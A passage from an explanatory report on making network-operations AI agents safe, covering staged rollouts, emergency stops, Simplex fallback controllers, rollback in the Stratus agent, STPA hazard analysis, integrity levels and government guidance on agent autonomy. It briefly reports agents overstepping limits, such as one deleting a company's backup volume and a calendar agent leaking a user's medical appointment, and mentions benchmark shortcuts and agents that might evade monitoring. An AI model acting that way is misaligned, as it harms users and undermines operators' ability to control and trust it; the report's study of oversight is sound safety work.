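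Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the results and automatically reverses a change if they are bad. If the bot software now receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one. If there is no usable previous file, it lets traffic through with less protection against bots. In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the November outage, and predicted that a repeat of the fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic.

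### Automatic stops and separate cells

An automatic stop, or circuit breaker, halts a process when a measurement crosses a set limit. After the February outage, Tuber and Trumic wrote that Cloudflare would add one for changes that are too fast or too broad. For example, a limit of 100 withdrawals in ten minutes would have stopped the clean-up program in less than five minutes.

A stop triggered by the number of changes can work before anyone knows what is wrong, but it will also interrupt some legitimate bulk work, which a person then has to approve. Operators can combine it with a stop triggered by the errors customers encounter, which can catch a wider range of faults, but only after customers are affected.

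People must also be able to stop an agent. Smith and Palin require several independent controls, including one that shuts the agent down and one that pauses its repairs while it keeps monitoring the network. The agent must not delay a stop or ask for confirmation. During an outage, pausing repairs will often be more useful than shutting the agent down, because engineers still need its measurements.

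Stopping a change partway can itself do harm. In the earlier example of routers A and B, stopping after only B had changed its route would leave traffic looping between them. The software must therefore stop only in intermediate states identified as safe, and if it is not in one, it must first finish or reverse the current step.

Operators can limit the spread further by dividing a service into cells, independent copies that each serve some of the customers. With ten equal cells, a fault confined to one affects a tenth of the customers. Cloudflare has done this with the system that runs its customers' programs, where one part serves only free customers and receives changes first.

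The cells must not share anything that can spread the fault. Ten cells that all load the same faulty file will fail together. Automatic failover can also defeat the isolation. When one of ten cells fails and the other nine take over its customers, each receives about 11% more traffic. If overload or an unusual kind of request caused the first failure, that traffic may bring down the next cell, much as redirected traffic spread the Microsoft disruption of November 2026. Keeping the failed cell's customers offline may then be better than moving them, although staff will find that choice hard during an outage.

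### Handing control to a simpler system

Halting a change is not enough when a system needs continuous control. Runtime assurance addresses this by monitoring a complex controller and switching to a simpler, trusted one when the system nears a safety limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the complex controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying another aircraft, called three times over the radio. An automatic system then levelled the wings of the student's aircraft and pulled it out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

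The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex design, which has three parts:

- **The advanced controller** performs well, but engineers cannot prove that it is safe.
- **The trusted controller** is simpler and usually less efficient, and engineers have verified it.
- **The decision module** applies a switching rule that determines which of the two is in charge.

The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller before the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The module has to switch while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for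 how far the system could move before the next check.

Suppose a network link can carry 100 units of traffic and its load can grow by at most five units a minute. The decision module checks the load once a minute, and the trusted controller needs three minutes to move traffic elsewhere. The load could grow by five units before the next check and by another 15 while the traffic is being moved. The module must therefore switch to the trusted controller once the load passes 80. At 85 the link still works normally, but it may already be too late to prevent an overload.

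The module also needs a rule for handing control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the module wait until the system has settled under the trusted controller, because control might otherwise pass back and forth repeatedly.

This design suits operators who often replace their AI models, because they do not have to verify the safety mechanism again each time. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that operators still need some confidence in the advanced controller. If an agent constantly approaches the limits, the trusted controller will end up running the system most of the time.

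Networks are a harder problem than aircraft because they have no single manoeuvre that is nearly always safe, as levelling the wings is for an aircraft. Switching a network off causes the outage the operator wants to avoid. The trusted controller could freeze the configuration and leave routing to the ordinary protocols, but that may not help if the load keeps growing. It could also drop less important traffic according to a fixed plan, but someone must first decide whose traffic is less important.

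Engineers also know less about which states are recoverable in a network than in an aircraft. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the quality of the switching rule depends on this knowledge. An aircraft follows well-understood physics, but network load depends on customers and on how their software retries failed requests. Belter and Głąbowski add that a network has many controllers, some acting within milliseconds and others over hours, so one controller's action can make another's fallback unsafe.

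A state that is safe for one part may also endanger the whole, as disconnected power plants did in the Iberian blackout.

The trusted controller must keep working when the advanced one fails. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. An operating-system fault that crashes the trusted controller or the decision module removes that protection. Running an agent and its fallback on the same server creates the same weakness.

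### Rolling back a change

An operator needs an accurate record of the earlier state to roll back a change. Smith and Palin require the agent to save the affected settings immediately before it acts, and to abandon the repair if it cannot save them. The record must also be stored where the change cannot affect it, unlike PocketOS's backups, which were in the volume that an agent deleted.

After a repair, the agent has to take new measurements, because stored ones may predate the repair. Under Smith and Palin's draft, repeated alarms about the same problem are normally suppressed for five minutes. The agent must bypass this suppression during the check, or a persistent fault could appear to be fixed. If the equipment has not improved, or shows even a warning-level deterioration, the agent restores the saved state and calls a person.

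Zhao and colleagues consider a service recovered only when it meets its targets again and its queues have returned to an acceptable length. One healthy reading is not enough to establish recovery, as the earlier example of the restarted payment service shows.

Restoring an old configuration can also erase someone else's work. Suppose an agent changes a firewall at 10:00 and an engineer adds an urgent security rule at 10:05. If the agent restores the configuration from before its change at 10:10, it deletes the engineer's rule. Reversing only the agent's change would keep the rule but produce a combination of settings that nobody has tested.

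Some effects of a change cannot be reversed. A rollback cannot connect an emergency call that has already failed, or restore data if no copy exists. Smith and Palin allow actions without a rollback only for faults of the highest severity. They list clearing a device's counters as a gentle action. This does not disturb traffic, but it may destroy evidence engineers need to find the cause of a fault.

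Reversing a change can take much longer than stopping it. In Cloudflare's February outage, engineers stopped the program after 50 minutes but needed over four more hours to restore every address block. For most blocks, Cloudflare or the customer only had to resume announcing them. About 300 had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to resend those settings to every machine. Tuber and Trumic acknowledge that Cloudflare did not yet have a system for returning quickly to a saved working state. The program was part of Cloudflare's effort to replace risky manual work with safer automation.

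### Stratus and transactional non-regression

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, try to turn rollback into a guarantee that an agent will not leave a system worse than it found it. Their system, Stratus, is the agent that Clark and colleagues later tested. It measures the severity of a fault as

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here s is the state of the system, |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service commitments, and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The operator chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

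Stratus carries out each repair as a transaction, an idea from databases in which a group of changes either takes effect as a whole or leaves no trace:

1. It records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, Stratus keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them in reverse order.

In one example, the severity starts at 15, rises to 22 while Stratus takes a service down to upgrade it, and ends at 11, so Stratus keeps the upgrade. In another, Stratus installs a faulty software version and the severity rises from 15 to 30. Stratus then undoes the changes, and the severity returns to 15.

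Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional non-regression, which means that between transactions, the severity never exceeds its level when Stratus first detected the fault. They prove this by showing that no step can raise the severity. Reading data changes nothing, Stratus keeps a transaction only if it has not raised the severity, and undoing a transaction restores the state before it.

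The proof rests on three assumptions:

- **Only one agent changes the system at a time.** Stratus enforces this among its own agents, but an engineer or another company's controller could still make a change during a transaction.
- **Undoing restores the earlier state exactly.** Stratus rejects commands that it cannot undo, or replaces them with ones that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that a perfect undo is not practical for everything, including some application data and interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.
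- **Each transaction has a limited length.** The limit of 20 commands restricts how complicated a repair can become before Stratus checks the result.

The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In the faulty software example, the severity doubled before Stratus reversed the change, which would have affected real customers. The formula can also favor a repair that leaves the system less able to survive another fault. If all the weights are 1, a repair that clears three alerts but disables two machines lowers the severity from 3 to 2, so Stratus would keep it.

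Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, using the model GPT-4o:

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts with undoing | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless Stratus first undid the failed attempt's changes. This is good evidence for rollback, although 13 problems are a small sample. The agent was often wrong, since its first plan worked on only two of the 13 problems. It retried at least five times on more than 30% of them.

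Stratus also solved nine (50%) of ITBench's 18 repair problems, compared with about 9% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight problems, Stratus relied on restarting components, the shortcut that Clark and colleagues criticised in ITBench. All these tests used emulated systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, finds that the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from software repositories and test systems.

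### When the repair tools fail too

A rollback is useless if nobody can reach the equipment. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went down for about six hours, according to Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk from Meta, as the company is now called. Facebook (2021) published this account the day after the outage:

1. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the available capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.
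2. Facebook's DNS servers lost contact with the data centres. Their software treated this as a sign of a local fault and stopped announcing the servers to the internet. The servers still worked, but nobody outside could reach them.
3. Engineers lost their normal remote access, which depended on the failed network. Their out-of-band access, a supposedly separate route for emergencies, was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate.
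4. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. Security measures slowed their entry, and the equipment was hard to modify even for someone standing next to it.

The DNS rule made sense for one site, because customers are better served by a site that still has a connection, but it did great harm when every site followed it at once. Limiting how many sites may withdraw for the same reason could have kept the names available, though the services behind them would still have been unreachable.

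Facebook relied on the audit tool to stop dangerous commands, and when the tool failed, nothing else stopped the command. A simple, separate limit on how much of the backbone one command may disconnect might have done so. Outsiders cannot judge how easily Facebook could have caught the bug in the tool, because the company declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about it.

Rogers lost remote access in 2022 because its management network ran over the core that had crashed. Facebook had a second route for remote access, but that also failed, and the company did not explain why in its account. A separate management network therefore needs its own links, routers and power, and engineers must be able to log in and find equipment without the main network's login or DNS systems. The most convincing test is to cut off the main network in a drill and see whether engineers can still reach the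 routers.

Cloudflare had a similar weakness, because it protects its own systems with the login products it sells. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and they could use only a few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. Emergency access gives attackers another way in, so it needs strong protection. Facebook judged that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage.

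Operations agents may also be unavailable in a large outage. Smith and Palin's draft requires an agent to stop making repairs if it cannot reach its language model, notify a person, write to its log or read the equipment's measurements. These precautions are sensible, but a single network failure could trigger them on every router at once and leave all the repairs to people.

Those people need practice. If agents take over nine in ten incidents, an engineer who used to handle ten a month will handle one, and it will probably be unusual. Facebook's engineers had long run "storm" drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped them restore services gradually after the outage, when a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical equipment and caused new crashes. But the engineers had never rehearsed losing the backbone. An operator that relies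 on agents should also run some drills with the agents switched off.

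## Assessing the risk with the methods of safety engineering

Checks, staged rollouts and rollbacks reduce the harm an agent can do, but an operator still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power have made such decisions for decades. Their methods also work for operations agents, although some need evidence that is hard to collect for a language model.

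### Hazard, risk and tolerable risk

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, for example, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Engineers can control the release but not the wind that might carry the material to a city.

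In a network, the loss might be that people in a city cannot call an ambulance. The hazard is that the city's links cannot carry its traffic, and one possible cause is a digger cutting a cable.

Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given setting. Suppose an operator decides that an agent may disconnect a city no more than once in 20 years, and that in trials, about once a month, the agent requests a change that would disconnect a city. At that rate, it would make 240 such requests in 20 years, so the checks together may miss no more than one in 240, or about 0.4%.

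CISA and its partners use "safety" only for physical harm to people or property. A network outage that blocks emergency calls can be a safety failure in this sense, but most outages are not.

### Methods that look for failed parts

Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examine the parts of a system one at a time and work out how each could fail and what would happen next. For example, if the disk that stores an agent's log fills up, the agent can no longer count its recent repairs, so it must stop making repairs.

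A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a city with three network links loses its connection only if all three fail. If each link is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are down at once one billionth of the time.

These methods suit broken cables and worn-out parts, but they work less well when no component has failed. In the earlier example of a city with three links, the software approved two agents' repairs seconds apart, which overloaded the last link. All the links had been working, and the software had followed its rules. A fault tree that contained only broken links would not have included this overload.

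An analyst could add "the software approves two repairs at once" to the tree, but would have to think of it first and would have little basis for estimating its probability. Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods assume parts behave the same way together as they do alone, and fail at random with a measurable frequency. Software and people do not fit these assumptions.

One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was supposed to shut down its engines on landing. Sensors in its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

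Calculated failure rates can also be wrong for hardware. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery had predicted that a certain malfunction would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

### An STPA of taking a link out of service

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for identifying commands that could put a system into a hazardous state, whether or not anything has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends it for AI because a control loop can cause a loss even when every component works properly.

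The analysis has four steps. The example below applies them to the city with three links, each of which can carry 100 of the city's 180 units of traffic.

**1. Analysts define the losses and hazards.** Here, the loss is that people in the city cannot make calls, and the hazard is that the network sends traffic over a link that cannot carry it. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, so the network must never send traffic over such a link.

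**2. Draw the control structure.** This shows who or what can give commands, and what information comes back:

- The operator, a person, sets the policy and can stop the agent. Alarms and the log show the operator what the agent is doing.
- The agent reads measurements from the network and asks the gate to take a link out of service or put it back.
- The gate accepts or refuses each request. Only the gate has credentials for the network controller.
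- The network controller turns an accepted request into commands for the routers and reports whether they obeyed.
- The routers move the traffic and report the state and load of each link.

**3. Find the unsafe commands.** Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Each unsafe case leads to a requirement:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement |
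|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | Link 1 is losing a third of its data, but the agent leaves it in service | If a link loses more than 1% of its data for two minutes and the agent has not acted, the monitoring system must call an engineer |
| Giving it causes harm | The agent takes link 1 out while link 2 is already out, so link 3 receives 180 units | The gate must refuse unless the remaining links can carry the load, according to the routers' own readings and counting approved work as already begun |
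| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller shuts link 1 before the routers have moved its traffic | The controller must confirm that a link carries no customer traffic before shutting it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Link 1 stays out for hours after its repair. Link 2 then fails, and link 3 receives 180 units | Every removal must have a time limit. When it expires, the gate must restore the link if it passes a test, or else call an engineer |

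*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) recommends describing each unsafe case by naming the controller, the command and the circumstances. For example, an engineer can test the case "the agent takes link 1 out while link 2 is already out", whereas "the agent acts unsafely" is too vague to test.

**4. Explain how each case could happen.** The gate might accept the request in the second row because its reading of link 2 is out of date. A correct command may also fail to take effect. For example, the controller might report that link 2 is back in service when the router has not carried out the command, and the gate would then count capacity that does not exist. The gate should therefore check the router's own reading after every command.

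The first row is easy to overlook because most rules for agents list forbidden actions, and neither an allow list nor a block list can catch an agent that fails to act.

The third row conflicts with Smith and Palin's draft rules, which forbid an agent from making repairs in which one step depends on another. To follow both, an operator would have to give the network controller a single operation that moves the traffic, confirms that the link is empty and then shuts it down.

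STPA can take a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA has required far fewer resources than the older methods and has found every cause those methods found, plus many more. But Leveson and Thomas are leading developers of STPA, and other researchers see the resources it requires as the main obstacle to wider use.

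STPA also does not estimate how likely each case is, so it cannot by itself show that a risk is tolerable. Operators still need fault trees and FMEA for parts such as power supplies and disks.

### What STPA has found in AI agents

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that analysis of each component alone is not enough for AI agents, because security risks often come from how models, people, tools and safeguards interact. They recommend STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, along with a related method called CAST for investigating incidents.

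Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though no tool has malfunctioned and no attacker is involved.

The analysis led to two requirements, which the researchers turned into rules that software outside the model can enforce. Private details must not reach people who are not attending the event, and every change must lead to one email to each attendee. The second rule is part of a "mustlist", the researchers' term for a list that requires actions instead of forbidding them. A similar list could require a network agent to take a faulty link out of service.

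The researchers then used a program called Alloy to search a formal model of the agent for sequences of actions that broke the rules. It quickly found leaks of private data when the rules were not enforced and none when they were, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under enforcement. The search covered only a model and sequences up to a fixed length, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement software. The result also depends on private data being labeled correctly.

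Doshi and colleagues argue that agents should have narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. The argument is also strong in network operations, where an engineer can list the ways that taking a link out of service might go wrong but could not do the same for "keep the network healthy".

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside a typical AI company. One unsafe case was a shutdown command that came after the agent had done harm. The safety team might have recognised the problem in time but needed several approvals, or the warning might have been waiting in a queue. Testing the shutdown command alone would reveal neither cause of delay.

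Another method, FRAM, looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a failure. In one pattern, several safeguards weaken together over months. Staff add exceptions to the permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more changes in the same amount of time. Each decision seems reasonable, but they all come from the same pressure to work faster. Another pattern appears overnight, when the company installs a new model but keeps its monitoring tuned to the old one.

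Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of these patterns occurs in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw the control structure differently and find different hazards. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, which might not hold for an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

Language models can reduce the work of an STPA, but they are also another possible source of error. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of ways a command could go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a class of AI-assisted safety tools and identified hazards such as a model call missing from the log, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report released with known errors. If an operator uses the same model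 for the agent and its hazard analysis, the analysis may miss the same dangers the agent does.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when pressure is too high or refusing a change that would overload a link. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) set how reliable such a function must be. For functions in frequent or continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times as strict as the one below.

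The operator in the earlier example can tolerate one disconnected city in 20 years, or about 175,000 hours. If the gate is the only protection, this target falls within level 1, the lowest.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a particular function. If a supplier describes an agent as "SIL 2", a buyer should ask which function has that rating. The rating might cover only the agent's emergency stop, in which case it would not be evidence of the quality of the agent's repairs.

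The standard is mainly for functions whose failure could harm people or the environment. Engineers can also use it to protect equipment or products when a failure would have serious economic consequences, according to the scope of a draft third edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*.

Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in its requirements, design or code. The standard therefore uses more than failure rates and requires developers to follow prescribed methods of specification, review and testing, which become stricter at higher levels. These methods suit a gate with a few hundred lines of rules, but they are much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and reviewers have no complete specification to compare it with.

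### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed n actions without a serious failure. If its true chance of failure is p per action, and the actions are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that has completed 10,000 actions without a failure could still have a failure rate of about three in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, but this record is not enough to establish that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 actions on average has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure.

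The same rule works for time. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years:

| Integrity level | Maximum rate of dangerous failure | Failure-free operation needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

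A single failure during the test would raise the 34 years to 54.

Operators also replace their models often. If an operator installs a new one every three months, each model builds up at most three months of operating history. A perfect record over that time is compatible with a failure rate of one a month. IEC 61508 allows developers to use a component's operating history as "proven in use" evidence, but a new model starts without one. IEC has revised its guidance on such evidence for the new edition.

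Running many copies in parallel can shorten the wait. A thousand agents on a thousand separate networks would accumulate 300,000 hours in less than 13 days. Those hours are useful evidence if failures are independent and conditions during the 13 days are typical of those the agents will face later.

Test results are misleading when the test conditions differ from those in later operation. A test in June will not include the winter peak in demand or a security certificate that expires in October. Such a test would probably also have missed the dormant defect behind Microsoft's outage of November 2026, however many machines it included.

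Testing on networks that share a design also provides less evidence than testing on the same number of different designs. If a fault depends on the design and the thousand networks use only 20 designs, the test is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000. Twenty networks running for 300 hours each give 6,000 hours of testing. Even if no failure occurs in that time, the agents could still fail once every 2,000 hours, or about every 12 weeks. Tests on separate networks also cannot show what happens when many agents work on the same one.

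Evidence is even scarcer for rare conditions. In an earlier example, a network spent 1% of its time in a weakened state. If an agent takes 10,000 actions at random times, only about 100 will fall in that state. Even if all of them succeed, the failure rate in a weakened network could be as high as 3%. Testers can get better evidence by deliberately weakening test networks. If 3,000 trials on these networks all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.1%, provided the test networks behave like the real one.

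### Checks that share a weakness

Since nobody can test an agent for 34 years, operators often combine several checks that are each less reliable. If two checks each miss 1% of bad changes, and their misses are independent, only 0.01% of bad changes will get past both.

Engineers use a simple formula to allow for common-cause failures:

P(both miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here q is the share of bad changes that each check misses, and β is the share of those misses that have a common cause. If q is 1% and β is 10%, both checks miss 0.1% of bad changes through a common cause and another 0.008% by coincidence. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 times the figure for independent checks.

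The table applies this to the agent that makes one dangerous request a month. The operator wants no more than one disconnection in 20 years.

| Checks | Bad requests that get through | Average time between disconnections |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1% | 8 years |
| Two independent checks | 0.01% | 830 years |
| Two checks, 10% of misses shared | 0.11% | 77 years |
| Two checks, 60% of misses shared | 0.60% | 14 years |

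A third check would add little if it shared the same weakness. If all three checks shared 10% of their misses, about 0.1% of bad requests would still get through. The operator would gain more by finding and removing the common cause, such as a database that all the checks read.

The last row might describe two copies of one language model, but the 60% is an assumption. An operator could measure the actual share by giving both copies a large set of changes known to be bad. If each copy missed 100 out of 10,000, both would miss about 11 of the same changes with 10% of misses shared, and about 60 with 60% shared.

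The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, and multiple independent monitoring systems. Redundant agents can catch each other's random mistakes, but probably few of the mistakes that come from a model they share. For monitoring, a conventional program that reads the routers directly would probably catch more of what an agent misses than another copy of the agent's model would.

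The value of β can rise after the system goes into service if staff loosen several safeguards for the same reason, a pattern that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

### Why average losses mislead

The average harm from past failures is a poor guide to risk if a few very large outages cause most of the harm. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful changes each cause 100 customer-hours of lost service, and the other causes 10 million. The true average is about 10,100 customer-hours. An operator that has had 500 harmful changes has a 61% chance of never having had a large one, in which case it would calculate an average of 100, about a hundredth of the true figure.

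Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are rare but still common enough to matter a great deal. One simple example is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

X is the size of an outage, m is the smallest size, and α controls how quickly large outages become rarer. If α is 1.1, half of all outages are smaller than about 2m, but the average is 11m, and the largest 1% cause about two thirds of the total harm. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the calculated average tends to keep growing as more outages occur.

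Real outages cannot grow without limit, because every network has a finite number of customers, but cascading failures can produce a similar pattern up to that limit. If 12 million customers had lost service for all 26 hours of the 2022 Rogers outage, the harm would have equalled that of 312,000 outages that each cut off 1,000 customers for an hour.

Agents are hard to compare with engineers because the largest outages matter most and may not occur during the periods compared. An operator might find that average downtime fell by 30% in the three months after it introduced an agent. If no very large outage occurred in those months or in the earlier period, the comparison provides almost no evidence about the risk of one.

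Limiting the worst case can help more than preventing many small failures. With α at 1.1, only about one outage in 2,000 is more than 1,000 times the smallest size, m. Capping those outages at 1,000m would cut the average harm by almost half, from 11m to 6m. Limits on blast radius are valuable even if they rarely take effect. An operator should also report the largest credible loss next to the average.

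### A safety case for one narrow agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" that could serve as an outline for one. For each autonomy level, the contract lists the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must collect, gates, execution limits, rollout and rollback duties, and audit records.

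Consider an agent that takes single links out of service for repair in one region and later puts them back. The main claim might be that, with its present model and tools, the agent will disconnect a city no more than once in 20 years. That depends on several narrower claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can only ask to remove or restore one link | Testers use its credentials to try other commands, and all of them fail | It may find another login |
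| The gate knows the true state of every link | Engineers compare its readings with the routers' own | The readings may be wrong during a large fault |
| The checks miss no more than one bad request in 240 | They reject all of 720 planted bad requests | Real mistakes may be harder to recognise |
| Nobody can remove two links to the same city at once | Testers send simultaneous requests to the permit system | Engineers or other software may bypass it |
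| A removed link can return within a minute | Drills on live links | A faulty link may not restart |
| Engineers can stop the agent during an outage | Drills with the main network switched off | Staff may lose practice |
| The agent makes no more than one bad request a month | Three months of supervised operation | Its behaviour may change in a crisis or after an update |

The last claim is probably the weakest. If the agent makes three bad requests in three months, its true rate could still be as high as 2.6 a month. If the checks miss one bad request in 240, the city would then lose its connection about once every eight years instead of once every 20.

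A faulty model update could be much worse. If it led the agent to make five bad requests a day, and the checks let 0.11% of them through, the city would lose its connection about twice a year. The operator can reduce this risk by suspending the agent automatically after, say, three refused requests in a day. The safety argument then depends less on the agent behaving well and more on a simple counter that engineers can test.

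The claim about missed requests is also fragile, because the 720 planted requests show the required rate only if they resemble the mistakes the agent will make. If the people who designed the gate also wrote the test, they may have overlooked the same kinds of mistake in both. An independent team should write at least some of the requests and include cases in which the gate's information is wrong.

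The whole case also depends on the hazard analysis, and no test can prove that the list of hazards is complete. After each incident or near miss, the operator should therefore check whether the analysis had predicted it. If it had not, the operator should revise the case before the agent continues.

The safety case must also state when it stops being valid. A new model, an extra tool or a large rise in traffic should each trigger a review. To catch slower changes, which are easier to miss, Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to the rules, the time between an alarm and a person's response, and the number of changes agents make compared with the number reviewers can handle. If these figures get worse, the safeguards may no longer work as the case assumes, even if no rule has formally changed.

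### Standards for AI and functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment carrying out its safety functions correctly. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover its connection with AI in a technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which describes risks and available methods but does not set requirements.

A technical specification with the same title, TS 22440, is meant to add them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, the specification's first part covers AI that carries out part of a safety function, conventional software that keeps an AI system safe, and engineers' use of AI to develop a safety function. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026.

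The 61508 Association expects a new edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Voting on the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI and adds requirements on how independent safety assessors must be. Until it is published, the 2010 edition remains current.

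The new edition sorts AI software into three classes. Broadly, developers can assess class I software with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is yet known for class III. BSI's published draft scope applies the standard to class I, and to class II in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can still have an integrity level. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer for running an agent even though no part of the standard covers the agent's decisions.

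A language model that chooses network repairs probably belongs in class III, because no agreed method can show how often it will choose a dangerous one. An operator using these standards would do better to treat the agent as the source of the hazard and apply the integrity level to the gate. The gate can be conventional software, and TS 22440 is meant to cover this arrangement.

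## What governments and operators say about how much autonomy to allow

Cybersecurity agencies advise, in voluntary guidance, that a person approve any potentially seriously harmful action by an AI agent. Telecom operators have business targets for software to handle most faults without human help, because faults are numerous and some spread within seconds. EU and US law does little to settle how much autonomy to allow, and an operator can often report an outage without disclosing that an agent was involved.

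### What the agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance on operational technology (OT), CISA and its partners tell operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". The agencies accept that some AI will change control logic directly. In those cases they want points at which a person can step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

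They are firmer about language models, which can invent plausible but false information, and say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. An agent could still summarise a pump's maintenance history, but it should not decide whether the pump is safe to run.

Operators should also be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide beforehand how badly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. The agencies prefer to send data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI a standing connection into it. With that arrangement, an agent outside the network can analyze the data but cannot operate equipment such as valves.

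Most telecom and cloud equipment is information technology, so the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026 applies to it more directly. This guidance is also stricter. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to critical systems. Under the guidance, a person should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

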